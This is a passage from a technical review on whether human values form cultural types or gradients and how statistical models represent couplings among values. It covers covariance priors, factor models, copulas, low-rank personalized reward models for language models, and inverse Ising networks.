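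He therefore repeated the test with ethnolinguistic groups that had at least 50 respondents in the 2014–2015 round of Afrobarometer, an African opinion survey. Of the 187 groups in 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 (67.4%) clustered with others from their own country. All twelve of Liberia's groups clustered together, whereas Zambia's four groups were in four different clusters and Uganda's fourteen were spread across nine.

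The 67.4% needs a baseline, because van Pinxteren counted the largest set of groups that stayed together in each country. Every country, even Zambia, therefore contributes at least one group to the total. With 26 countries, the lowest possible score is 26 out of 187, or 14%, and chance would give more than that. The 67.4% is still well below the 90.6% for provinces.

Afrobarometer also asks mainly about democracy and governance. People who live under the same government may give similar answers about it even if their values differ, so the 67.4% may overstate how much people within a nation share values. Both studies also measured similarity by correlating profiles, which ignores how far each region is from the world average. A region that deviates slightly from that average on every question counts as identical to one that deviates ten times as much in the same pattern.

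Comparisons of religious groups support the same conclusion as the regional data. Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, found that people of different religions within a society differ much less in their values than people of different societies do. They suggest that schools and mass media pass on a national culture to everyone, whatever their religion.

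But people in the same country may still divide along lines that don't match province or religion. *Endogenous Partitions* describes a method that divides each of 81 societies into groups by people's answers to the World Values Survey. Splitting a society into two or three such groups reduced the distance between the answers of people in the same group about ten times as much as splitting it by predefined traits such as gender. Part of this advantage is automatic, because the method picks the split that minimises this same distance. In the United States, religious and moral values largely determined the split. Other algorithms learn such groups from people's choices instead of their survey answers.

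### Clusters of countries in moral choices

The Moral Machine was an online game in which visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected almost 40 million of these decisions. For each of the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, they estimated nine preferences, such as sparing the young over the old, women over men, people over pets and pedestrians crossing legally over jaywalkers. They then grouped countries with similar preferences step by step and identified three clusters.

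The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan as well as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some other countries with French influence. Players in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young, and those in the Southern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing people over pets. The preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was about equally weak in all three.

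Awad and colleagues note that the clusters broadly match the Inglehart–Welzel map. However, the clusters group Japan with Indonesia and Pakistan, while the map places Japan among the most secular societies and the other two close to the traditional end. They also group France with Latin America, while the map places France in Catholic Europe, some way from Latin America. If countries belonged to distinct types, the same groups should appear whichever values researchers measured. Some of the discrepancy may come from the samples, because people chose to play the game and many of them were young, male and educated. Another possible reason is that countries that agree about religion disagree about whom to save.

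Researchers also partly choose the number of clusters. A program that merges countries step by step will always produce a tree, even from countries spread evenly along a line, and the researcher can cut this tree into three branches or ten. Researchers have also fitted covariance models, which don't require a cut, to the same choices.

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology*, measure the distance between two countries without drawing boundaries between clusters. They use the fixation index, a measure geneticists use to compare populations. It gives the share of the total variation in answers that lies between the two countries. If 60% of people in one country agree with a statement and 40% in the other, the variance is 0.25 in the pooled population and 0.24 within each country. The index is (0.25 − 0.24)/0.25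 = 0.04, so 96% of the variation is within the countries despite the gap of 20 percentage points.

Muthukrishna and colleagues applied the index to World Values Survey data and ranked countries by their distance from the United States and from China. They also found that regions of the United States differ little from one another. The index gives a continuous scale of distance from any chosen country. But it compares answers to one question at a time, so it does not measure coupling among values. Neither does the Wasserstein distance that Zhao and colleagues used.

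### Do the dimensions hold together in every country?

All these comparisons assume that the questions measure the same thing everywhere, and researchers disagree about how to check this. The usual test starts from a model of each answer:

answer = τ + λη + error

Here η is the latent value, the loading λ is how much the answer rises per unit of η, and τ is the expected answer when η is zero. Researchers first check whether the same questions belong together in every country. They then check whether each λ is the same across countries, which they need to compare how the value relates to other things. To compare national averages, they also need each τ to be the same. Suppose people in two countries care equally about self-expression, but signing a petition is dangerous in one of them. Fewer people there will sign, so the country will look less self-expressive than it is.

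Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, ran such tests on individual answers to the questions behind the map. They found that the dimensions were coherent and comparable only in a handful of advanced post-industrial democracies. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, examined a later index by Welzel, which combines twelve questions about autonomy, gender equality, personal choice and political voice. He similarly found that the assumed structure was misspecified and did not hold across countries.

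Welzel and Inglehart (2016) replied in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* that these tests apply the wrong standard. They argue that a country-level index can be valid even if its parts do not correlate among individuals, because the parts define the index, as income and schooling define socio-economic status, and are not symptoms of one hidden attitude. They judge validity by whether national scores relate to things such as democracy as the theory predicts, and the scores do.

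Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) added a statistical argument in *Non-Invariance?* A question can't correlate strongly with others if nearly everyone in a country chooses the same end of the answer scale. If 5% of people accept abortion and 50% accept divorce, the correlation between the two answers is only 0.23 even when everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce. In a country where 50% accept each, it could reach 1. The two countries would fail the test even though people in both understood the questions the same way.

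Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) object in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that methods for ordered answers already deal with the ends of the answer scale. These methods assume that each person has a position on a hidden continuous scale and gives a particular answer once that position passes a threshold. They estimate the correlation between the hidden positions. Meuleman and colleagues also argue that too little theory supports the claim that the parts define the index.

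Their most damaging objection is that a correlation between an index and democracy is evidence for the index only if its scores are already comparable across countries. If people in authoritarian countries hide their support for protest, the index will correlate with democracy even if support is equally common everywhere. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) replied in *Against the Mainstream* that failed comparability tests are an arithmetical artefact of differences between national averages on scales with fixed endpoints, and that such failures have not reduced the predictive power of the emancipative values index.

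Each side is right about a different use of the data. Researchers can use an index to forecast a country's institutions if it does so accurately, regardless of how its components correlate among individuals. But accurate forecasts do not establish that the index measures the attitude it is named after, and Meuleman and colleagues have the better argument on this point.

The critics' main finding is that answers that go together in a few rich democracies go together less, or differently, elsewhere. This is directly relevant to a model of persons because it concerns the couplings between answers. Welzel and colleagues don't deny the finding but offer a reason for it, and the reason affects how to build the model. One set of couplings among hidden attitudes could serve all countries if the ends of the answer scale cause the differences and the model represents the thresholds. If people in different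 countries connect the issues differently, the model needs different couplings for them.

If the parts only define the score, as the defence of the index holds, two people can reach the same score in opposite ways, one by accepting divorce and the other by wanting more say in politics. A modeller who knows the score can then infer little about either answer.

### Does agreement on some issues predict agreement on others?

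In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested an assumption they call extrapolability, which is that if a language model agrees with a culture on a few issues, it will agree with it on others. This assumption depends on correlations among values, so they tested it on people as well as on models. For people, they used 65 countries' scores on Hofstede's six dimensions (power distance, individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence).

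They first grouped the countries on all six dimensions using K-means, which divides cases into a set number of clusters so that each case is close to its cluster's average. They then regrouped the countries using every possible smaller set of dimensions and compared each result with the full grouping. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of countries are together in both groupings or apart in both. The index is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical groupings.

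Groupings based on only one or two dimensions agreed with the full grouping at close to chance level. Agreement rose above 0.8 as the number of dimensions grew. Agreement also depended on which dimensions were included. Among people, it was higher for sets with indulgence and lower for sets with masculinity.

The rise in agreement towards 0.8 is weak evidence of coupling, because the full grouping includes the dimensions being tested. A set of five dimensions contains five sixths of the data behind the full grouping, so agreement would rise even if all six dimensions were independent. A stricter test would group countries on three dimensions and compare the result with a grouping on the other three.

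The low agreement at the start is also less informative than it looks, because sorting countries into groups discards most of the detail in a gradient. Suppose two normally distributed dimensions correlate at 0.6 across many countries, which is about the median correlation between the traditional axis and the 24 further questions. If a researcher splits the countries into a high and a low half on each dimension, about 70% of them land in the same half both times, and the adjusted Rand index is only 0.17. A correlation that would be very useful for prediction therefore looks almost like chance when the countries are sorted into two clusters. Khan and colleagues found that a country's group on one or two dimensions is a poor guide to its group on all six, but the scores themselves could still predict one another fairly well.

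The results for language models followed a similar curve. Khan and colleagues divided the 65 countries among five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and told each model to answer as people from its countries would. Indulgence and masculinity no longer stood out. Uncertainty avoidance strengthened the groupings and long-term orientation weakened them, so the models' answers were structured differently from the human scores. Some of this mismatch may reflect differences between the five models, since each answered for a different set of countries.

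In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues compared how people in 15 countries answered 180 opinion questions with how the same models answered when told to represent those countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another, or 1.9 times after the researchers optimised the prompt. For any of these countries, another country's data was a better guide than a model imitating that country. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

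### Gradients and regional groupings, but no bounded types

Inglehart and Welzel treat the zones on their map as a matter of judgement. The survey data determine where each society lies, but the boundaries follow the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations. They write that, with slight changes, they could have put Britain in Protestant Europe instead of the English-speaking zone, or drawn a Hispanic zone that joined Spain and Portugal to Latin America. The ex-communist zone overlaps five others. This flexibility would be hard to explain if there were gaps between the zones.

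However, the zones are informative. In *Exploring the Unknown*, Inglehart and Welzel compared how well a society's zone and its economy each explain its position. They measured the economy by national income per head and the make-up of the workforce.

| Share of variance explained | Traditional versus secular-rational | Survival versus self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Economy alone | 33% | 76% |
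| Cultural zone alone | 56% | 53% |
| Both | 76% | 79% |

On the survival axis, knowing a society's zone adds 3 percentage points to what its economy already explains, so the apparent clusters are mostly groups of countries with similar levels of wealth. On the traditional axis, the zone adds 43 points, far more than chance would plausibly produce. Societies with a shared religious or communist past resemble one another in ways their economies do not explain. For example, Protestant Europe is more secular than its wealth predicts, and the English-speaking countries are more traditional.

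Inglehart and Welzel also used these variables to predict where 64 societies would fall in the 1999–2001 surveys. On average, the true position lay within a circle covering less than 2% of the map's area, which on a square map means a radius of at most about 8% of the map's width. Most of these countries had taken part in earlier waves, and their earlier answers had helped set their zone's contribution to the prediction, so for them the test mainly shows that positions are stable. Predicting the positions of the twelve countries that had never taken part before was a harder test.

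A gradient between nations can also appear within a single country. *Is "regional culture" a meaningful concept?* studied 18,768 people in 60 regions of Russia and found a dimension from collectivism to individualism that resembles the one between nations and is similarly related to wealth. There would be no reason to expect this resemblance if national cultures were closed types.

The evidence therefore most strongly supports the view that cultures' values vary along gradients. It also supports using regional groupings to correct estimates based on those gradients, mainly for values about religion and authority, but it gives no good reason to think that cultures fall into separate types with clear boundaries. When data are scarce, a modeller can use a country's wealth and history to estimate its average values, but this would leave most of the differences among people unexplained, because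 they are differences within countries.

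## How does a learned model represent couplings as a covariance matrix?

Most differences in values are between people in the same country, so a model of a group has to describe how its members vary around the group's average. A covariance matrix is a table that describes this variation. It has a variance for each value dimension, which measures how much people differ on it, and a covariance for each pair of dimensions, which measures how far people who are above average on one tend to be above average on the other. A model that sets every covariance to zero treats the dimensions as uncorrelated.

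*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) includes such a matrix in its model of choices from the Moral Machine, an online game about a self-driving car with failed brakes. Players typically faced thirteen dilemmas in a session, and in each one they decided whether the car should stay on course or swerve.

### From a dilemma to a choice

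Kim and colleagues describe each outcome by whom it saves. They start with 24 counts, which cover the game's twenty characters and circumstances such as crossing on a red light. They then use a table of ones and zeros to convert these into 18 counts of more abstract features, such as young, old, female and doctor. Saving a female doctor adds one to both the female count and the doctor count.

As in the basic choice model, a person's utility u for an outcome is a weighted sum of these counts. Kim and colleagues call the weights, w₁ to w₁₈, the person's moral principles. The probability that the person chooses to swerve is:

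P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(swerve) − u(stay)))

Suppose that swerving saves one girl and staying on course saves two old men, and that a player's weights are 1.2 for young, 0.2 for female, 0.3 for old and zero for everything else. Swerving then has a utility of 1.4 and staying has 0.6. The difference is 0.8, so the player swerves with a probability of 69%.

### What the off-diagonal terms do

Each person has their own weights. Kim and colleagues assume that the 18 weights of every member of a group come from one multivariate normal distribution:

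w ~ Normal(m, Σ)

The list m contains the group's average weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix. The variances lie on the diagonal of Σ and show how much the members disagree about each feature. The covariances lie off the diagonal and let the model use what it learns about one weight to estimate another. If w₁ is known, the best estimate of w₂ is:

E(w₂ | w₁) = m₂ + (Σ₁₂ / Σ₁₁) × (w₁ − m₁)

Kim and colleagues give the example of infancy and pregnancy. Suppose that both weights have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and that someone's weight for infancy is 1 above the group's average. The model's estimate of their weight for pregnancy is then 0.6 above average, and the variance around that estimate falls from 1 to 0.64. If the average weight for pregnancy is 0.5 and two outcomes differ only in this feature, the estimated probability that this person saves the pregnant woman rises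 from 62% to 75%, ignoring the remaining uncertainty about the weight. With a covariance of zero, the estimate would stay at 62% whatever the person's weight for infancy. In practice the model has to infer weights from a few noisy choices, so its estimates shift less than this.

Their example is about a culture that values infancy highly, whereas Σ describes differences between people within one group. The model blurs this distinction, because it also uses Σ in the prior for the group's averages:

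m ~ Normal(0, Σ)

This assumes that averages are coupled across groups in the same way as weights are coupled across people, although the two patterns of coupling can differ. The assumption probably matters little when the model is fitted to one large group, because the members' choices largely determine the averages, but it would matter more for a small group.

### A prior that favours weak correlations

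Eighteen dimensions have 18 averages, 18 variances and 153 covariances (18 × 17 / 2). As an illustration, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 99 Danish players, who had made 1,287 yes-or-no choices in total. From these, the model had to estimate 189 numbers about the group and 1,782 individual weights. Many different covariance matrices would fit such data about equally well, so the prior strongly influences the result.

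They used the LKJ prior, which takes its name from the statisticians Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe. It gives each possible table of correlations R a probability density that depends on the determinant of R and on a setting η (eta):

density of R ∝ (det R)^(η − 1)

The determinant is 1 when all the correlations are zero, and it falls to 0 as one dimension becomes perfectly predictable from the others. According to Stan's *Correlation Matrix Distributions*, a reference page for software that fits Bayesian models, η = 1 makes all tables of correlations equally probable, while a higher η makes tables with correlations near zero more probable. Kim and colleagues set η to 2. With two dimensions, the determinant is 1 − r², so at that setting a correlation of 0.5 is three quarters as probable as a correlation of zero, and a correlation of 0.9 is about a fifth as probable.

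The same η pulls correlations much closer to zero when there are more dimensions. Distribution Explorer's *Lewandowski-Kurowicka-Joe (LKJ) distribution* gives the prior for each correlation as a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to η − 1 + K/2, where K is the number of dimensions. For 18 dimensions and η = 2, both parameters are 10. Rescaled to run from −1 to 1, this distribution puts 95% of its probability between −0.42 and 0.42. Even η = 1 gives a range of −0.44 to 0.44, because strong correlations restrict one another. For example, if one value correlates at 0.9 with two others, those two cannot correlate at −0.9 with each other.

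In the surveys that Rudnev and colleagues combined, openness and conservation correlated at −0.73 on average. For any given pair of the 18 features, the LKJ prior puts the chance of a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, at roughly one in ten thousand. If two features were that strongly coupled, plenty of data would overcome the prior, but a few hundred choices might not, and the model would then understate the coupling. The LKJ prior covers only correlations, so a full model also needs a prior for the 18 variances, which Kim and colleagues' formulas omit.

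Software has to search only among tables of correlations that are possible. Stan recommends working with a Cholesky factor, which builds each dimension from the ones before it. For two dimensions with standard deviations s₁ and s₂, this means drawing two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂, and setting:

w₁ = m₁ + s₁z₁

w₂ = m₂ + s₂(r z₁ + √(1 − r²) z₂)

The two weights have correlation r because both contain z₁. Any value of r between −1 and 1 gives a valid result, and the same construction works for 18 dimensions.

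### The test on Moral Machine choices

To test the model, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 players who had completed at least one session and kept each player's first thirteen choices. From these players they sampled groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. The model learned from each player's first eight choices and predicted the other five, so the largest group provided 1,024 choices for training and 640 for testing.

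They compared the model with three benchmarks. The last row of this table is a comparison they did not run.

| Model | Weights on | Own weights for each person | Learns from other people | Covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared character weights | 24 characters and circumstances | No | Yes | No |
| Shared feature weights | 18 features | No | Yes | No |
| Separate persons | 18 features | Yes | No | No |
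| Full model | 18 features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Full model with covariances set to zero* | 18 features | Yes | Yes | No |

The full model and the two benchmarks with shared weights were more accurate with larger groups. The separate-persons benchmark did not improve, because other people's choices do not affect its estimates. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies but give no numbers in the text.

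They reasonably attribute the full model's advantage over the separate-persons benchmark to the group hierarchy, but the hierarchy has several parts. Eight choices cannot determine 18 weights, so a model that has learned the group's average weights can use them to fill the gaps. The full model also learns how much people disagree about each feature, which determines how much it relies on the average. Neither of these requires a covariance. The experiment therefore shows that learning about a group helps to predict its members, but it doesn't show that couplings contribute anything.

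Running the same model with the covariances set to zero would isolate their contribution. The difference might be small, and with 640 test choices, an accuracy near 75% would have a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, so the comparison would need many repeated samples. Sampling players from one country at a time would also help. The model treated each sample as one group, but the players in the test came from the whole website, so the covariances could include correlations that arise only from pooling countries.

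Kim and colleagues offer response times as further support. Among 1,727 American players, decisions took longer when the model's predicted probability was close to 50%. This suggests that the estimated utilities capture how hard a dilemma is, but a model without covariances might show the same pattern.

In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) fitted a single set of weights for everybody to 12.5 million decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians to save. A model that counted every character equally predicted 57.1% of the choices. Giving each character its own weight raised this to 73.2%, and adding terms for swerving and illegal crossing raised it to 76.3%. A neural network reached 77.4%. These figures are not directly comparable with the results of Kim and colleagues, who used less data and a wider range of dilemmas, but they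 suggest that a model of an average player achieves most of the accuracy possible on this kind of data.

Covariances between people's weights cannot express an interaction, where the weight given to one value depends on the rest of the dilemma. For example, when a pregnant woman crossing illegally was up against a cat crossing legally, 77.9% of players saved the woman, but the weighted-sum model with 76.3% accuracy predicted only 41.1%. The model subtracted the same penalty for illegal crossing as in any other dilemma, whereas players seem to give the law little weight when choosing between a human and an animal. When Agrawal and colleagues added terms for six types of dilemma, such as humans against animals, accuracy rose to 77.1%.

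### Fewer numbers through latent factors

A full covariance matrix has to learn every pair separately. A factor model saves numbers by assuming that a few latent factors produce all the covariances:

w = m + Bf + e

A person has a score f on each factor, and the table B of loadings says how strongly each factor affects each value. The remainder e is specific to one value and unrelated to everything else. If the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, the covariance matrix is:

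Σ = BBᵀ + D

BBᵀ is the table of loadings multiplied by its transpose (the same table with rows and columns swapped), and D is a diagonal table of the remainders' variances. The covariance of two different values is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. Suppose there is one factor, every value is scaled to a variance of 1, and the loadings are 0.8 for tradition, 0.7 for conformity and −0.6 for stimulation. Tradition and conformity then correlate at 0.56, tradition and stimulation at −0.48, and conformity and stimulation at −0.42. Here three loadings give three correlations, but for ten values, ten loadings would give 45.

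Schwartz's circle of values fits this form neatly. Steinmetz and colleagues modelled the correlation between two values as b₀ + b₁ cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. If b₀ and b₁ are not negative, three factors produce exactly this curve. On one factor, every value has the same loading, √b₀, which can stand for a person's habit of giving high answers. On the other two, a value at angle α on the circle has loadings of √b₁ cos α and √b₁ sin α. For values at angles α and β, the products add up to:

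b₀ + b₁(cos α cos β + sin α sin β) = b₀ + b₁ cos(α − β)

A modeller who assumes that the ten values lie on a circle can describe all 45 correlations between them with two constants and ten angles, but the model then cannot represent any real departure from the circle.

Factor models in general represent broad patterns well but isolated pairs badly. If infancy and pregnancy are closely coupled with each other but not with anything else, a three-factor model will either miss the link or use one of its factors to represent it.

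### Keeping the answers as they are with copulas

Survey answers rarely follow a normal distribution. Most people in a country may tick the top of a four-point scale for the importance of family, for example. A copula lets a modeller keep each question's marginal distribution exactly as it is and choose the dependence between questions separately:

F(x₁, x₂, …) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂), …)

F₁(x₁) is the share of people whose answer to question 1 is x₁ or lower, and F is the share whose answer to every question i is xᵢ or lower. The copula C is the function that computes F from the shares for the individual questions. In 1959 the mathematician Abe Sklar proved that every joint distribution has such a function. If C multiplies the shares, the answers are independent.

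The Gaussian copula uses a normal distribution to model how answers to different questions depend on each other. To simulate a person, the modeller draws one hidden number per question from a normal distribution with the chosen correlations, finds the percentile of each number, and gives the person the answer at that percentile of the real distribution of answers to that question. If 70% of people call family very important, any simulated person whose hidden number is in the top 70% gives that answer. For ordered answers, this is the model of hidden positions and thresholds that Meuleman and colleagues recommend for comparing countries.

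The two policies that each have 50% support show how the copula works. If the hidden correlation is ρ, the share of people who support both policies is:

1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This gives 50% when ρ is 1, 25% when it is 0 and 0% when it is −1, matching the three populations with identical totals. A hidden correlation of 0.6 gives 35%. Because the totals stay at 50% whatever ρ is, a modeller could take them from a large survey and estimate ρ from a smaller one that asked the same people both questions.

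The choice of copula is an assumption. In a Gaussian copula with a correlation below 1, answers to two questions become nearly independent as they get more extreme. If a country has a small devout minority that gives the top answer to every question about religion, the model may produce too few such people even if it gets all the correlations right. Other copulas allow stronger links at the extremes, but a modeller needs many respondents to tell which one fits.

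The table shows how many numbers each form needs, excluding the averages in the covariance models. The counts are for three factors and, for the copulas, four possible answers to each question, so three thresholds describe each marginal distribution.

| Questions | Full covariance matrix | Three factors | Gaussian copula, all correlations | Gaussian copula, three factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 37 | 75 | 57 |
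| 18 | 171 | 69 | 207 | 105 |
| 50 | 1,275 | 197 | 1,375 | 297 |
| 250 | 31,375 | 997 | 31,875 | 1,497 |

Copulas separate marginals from dependence, but they do not reduce the number of parameters needed to describe the dependence. Factors do, because the number of parameters then grows in proportion to the number of questions instead of its square. Even the full matrix is small compared with the complete joint distribution. Ten questions with four answers each have about a million possible combinations of answers, and for 250 such questions the number of combinations has 151 digits.

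If 200 people answer 250 questions, some weighted sums of the answers will not vary at all among them. A covariance matrix computed directly from the data then implies that these sums are the same for everyone, which makes it unusable for many purposes. A factor model avoids this problem as long as each value keeps some variance of its own.

### Low-rank reward models

Developers of language models have a similar problem when raters disagree. They train a reward model to score responses, using people's choices between pairs of responses, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A single reward model averages over the raters' preferences. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. The reward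 model gives the two responses about the same score, which suits neither user.

One remedy resembles a factor model. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, imagine a table with a row for each user and a column for each possible response, containing the user's reward for that response. They assume that the table has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows:

reward for user i = wᵢ₁R₁ + wᵢ₂R₂ + … + wᵢB R_B

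The functions R₁ to R_B score any response to any prompt, and all users share them. Bose and colleagues compute the scores from the 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent a prompt and response. They learn the functions and the users' weights together. For a new user, they keep the functions fixed and learn only the B weights, so a few comparisons may be enough.

Couplings enter through the shared functions. If C is the covariance matrix of the users' weights, the covariance between users' rewards for responses a and b is:

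Cov(a, b) = R(a)ᵀ C R(b)

Here R(a) is the list of the B scores for response a. With five functions, C has only 15 separate numbers, but C and the functions together determine the covariance for every pair of responses, including responses that nobody has rated. This is the factor model without the diagonal term D.

Several other models use the same idea. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also gives each user a list of weights on shared reward functions. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) justifies the low rank by citing findings that a few latent factors often govern how people's preferences vary.

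The evidence that the method predicts individuals better is weak. Bose and colleagues tested it on PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with language models. They reported 71.0% accuracy on users who were not in the training data, against 61.0% for a single reward model. But Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found an error in the published code, which stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected response as a list. The rejected responses therefore had extra brackets and quotation marks, which a model could use to identify the preferred one. When they corrected the error, accuracy in their runs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model. They add, citing private correspondence with the LoRe team, that the error affected the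 published accuracies.

### What the learned factors can be read as

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) proposes that each learned feature can be interpreted as a criterion that people use to express their preferences. If so, the covariances between users' weights on these features would show how the criteria are coupled. But different sets of features can produce the same predictions, so accurate predictions are not enough to establish that the learned features match people's criteria.

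Suppose a user's reward is 2R₁ + R₂. The same reward can be written as 1.5S₁ + 0.5S₂, where S₁ = R₁ + R₂ and S₂ = R₁ − R₂. Rewriting every user's reward this way leaves all predictions the same but changes the weights and the correlations between them. If the weights on R₁ and R₂ are uncorrelated across users, with variances of 4 and 1, the weights on S₁ and S₂ have a correlation of 0.6. No comparison between responses could show which description is right. Eldagla and colleagues prove this in general for weights that can take any value, and conclude that a single learned function has no meaning of its own. Only the set of rewards that the functions can express together, and each user's total reward, are safe to interpret.

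Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by naming their 18 features in advance. Readers can tell what the weights for infancy and pregnancy refer to, even if the covariance between them is poorly estimated.

LoRe rules out many redescriptions by requiring each user's weights to be positive or zero and to add up to 1. But the fixed total forces negative correlations among the weights, just as centring does among survey answers. With five functions whose weights vary equally, the average correlation between weights must be −0.25, whatever the users are like. Because weights cannot be negative, LoRe also cannot use one function for both people who like a quality and people who dislike it. In simulated data with many such opposed users, Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe with one function predicted 51% of choices, while a model that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. LoRe needed a second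 function to match that model.

To separate what users share from what distinguishes them, Eldagla and colleagues split each user's weights into two parts:

wᵤ = w̄ + δᵤ

The part w̄ is the same for everybody, and δᵤ is the user's own deviation. The model was fitted to 200 users from Community Alignment, another large set of people's choices between responses, with a median of 225 comparisons each. It was 3 percentage points more accurate than the existing reward model. Setting every δᵤ to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the gain came from the shared part. The personal part showed no reliable benefit on PRISM either. For 60 new users, learning a personal part from five comparisons lowered accuracy by about one point compared with using the shared part alone.

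To check that the method can find personal differences when they exist, they altered the PRISM data so that two groups of users had opposite preferences along one direction. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. This makes it less likely that PRISM has too few comparisons per user, though real differences could be weaker than the ones they added or take a form that the model cannot represent. The results also depend on one existing reward model's representation of the text, which may have lost information about what divides people.

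Even the shared direction is hard to name. Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for concepts such as fluency and confidence, which they obtained by having a language model write contrasting responses. When they repeated this for six concepts with a second language model, the two directions for each concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, where 1 means identical, and the two for repetition were partly opposed. The shared direction's similarities to the concepts were far smaller, about 0.03 to 0.08, so a label such as "fluency" depends partly on which language model wrote the examples.

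## How do network and group models represent couplings?

A covariance matrix shows how strongly two values correlate, but not why. Tradition and security might correlate because each supports the other, or only because both go with conformity. Network models try to separate these cases by giving each pair of values its own direct link. Causal models also give each influence a direction. Group models instead divide people into clusters with different priorities.

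### Direct and indirect links

Poulsen and DeDeo (2022), in *Inferring Cultural Landscapes with the Inverse Ising Model*, took their network from physics. The Ising model originally described magnets, in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. In their version, each trait of a culture is a yes (+1) or a no (−1), and the probability of a whole combination of answers σ is:

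P(σ) = exp(h₁σ₁ + h₂σ₂ + … + J₁₂σ₁σ₂ + J₁₃σ₁σ₃ + …) / Z

Each trait has a bias h, and a positive bias favours a yes. Each pair of traits has a link J, which favours matching answers if positive and opposite answers if negative. Z is the sum of the exponentials over every possible combination, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists usually start from known biases and links and work out which combinations will appear. The inverse problem is to estimate the biases and links from observed combinations.

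Suppose three values form a chain, A–B–C, in which both links have a strength of 0.5 and all biases are zero. A and B then match with probability e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) = 0.73, so their correlation is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. The same holds for B and C. A and C match if both linked pairs match or neither does, which has a probability of 0.61. Their correlation is 0.46 × 0.46 = 0.21, even though they are linked only through B. Among people who give the same answer on B, knowing their answer on A does not help predict their answer on C.

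Researchers look for direct coupling between continuous scores with the partial correlation. Its numerator for A and C is r(AC) − r(AB) × r(BC), which is zero when A and C are linked only through B. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the network contains the same information as the covariance matrix, because the inverse of that matrix has a zero for every pair without direct coupling. A network with every possible link therefore predicts no better than the full matrix. The network needs fewer numbers only when most links are absent, as in a chain of ten values, which has nine links even though all 45 pairs correlate.

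Whether a coupling is direct depends on which other questions the survey includes. If the survey had left out B, the fitted network would contain a link of 0.22 between A and C.

### The least committed distribution

Many joint distributions have the same averages and pairwise correlations. The physicist E. T. Jaynes noted that, of these, the correctly fitted Ising form has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads probability as evenly as those averages and correlations allow. It therefore adds no dependence among three traits beyond what the pairs imply.

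This omission can matter. Suppose people accept a custom exactly when their answers to two other, unrelated questions match. If each of those questions splits people evenly, all three pairs of answers are uncorrelated, and the model treats the answers as independent even though any two of them determine the third. Poulsen and DeDeo cite studies in which patterns among three or more traits mostly followed from the patterns among pairs, but a modeller has to check this for each data set.

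### Estimating the links from incomplete records

Poulsen and DeDeo used the Database of Religious History, in which experts answer standard questions about religious groups. They chose 20 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a group has scriptures and whether it believes that supernatural beings punish people. Their 407 groups range from the Bronze Age to the present. The answers describe the beliefs and practices of groups, not the priorities of individual people, so the study is better evidence about the method than about how values are coupled in people.

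A model of 20 yes-or-no traits has 20 biases, 190 links and just over a million possible combinations of traits. Fitting it exactly requires summing over all the combinations, and each added trait doubles their number. Poulsen and DeDeo avoid this sum with an approximation called minimum probability flow, which compares each observed combination only with its neighbours, such as the 20 combinations that differ from it in one trait. The method adjusts the biases and links to make the observed combinations more probable than these neighbours.

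With so many numbers to estimate from so few groups, the fitted model can also assign almost no probability to anything absent from the data. Poulsen and DeDeo therefore add a penalty that pulls every bias and link towards zero, much as Kim and colleagues' prior favours weak correlations. They tested the penalty on simulated data and measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the fitted distribution equals the true one. With 128 records and links about as strong as in real cultural data, the penalty reduced the divergence from 2.3 to 0.56.

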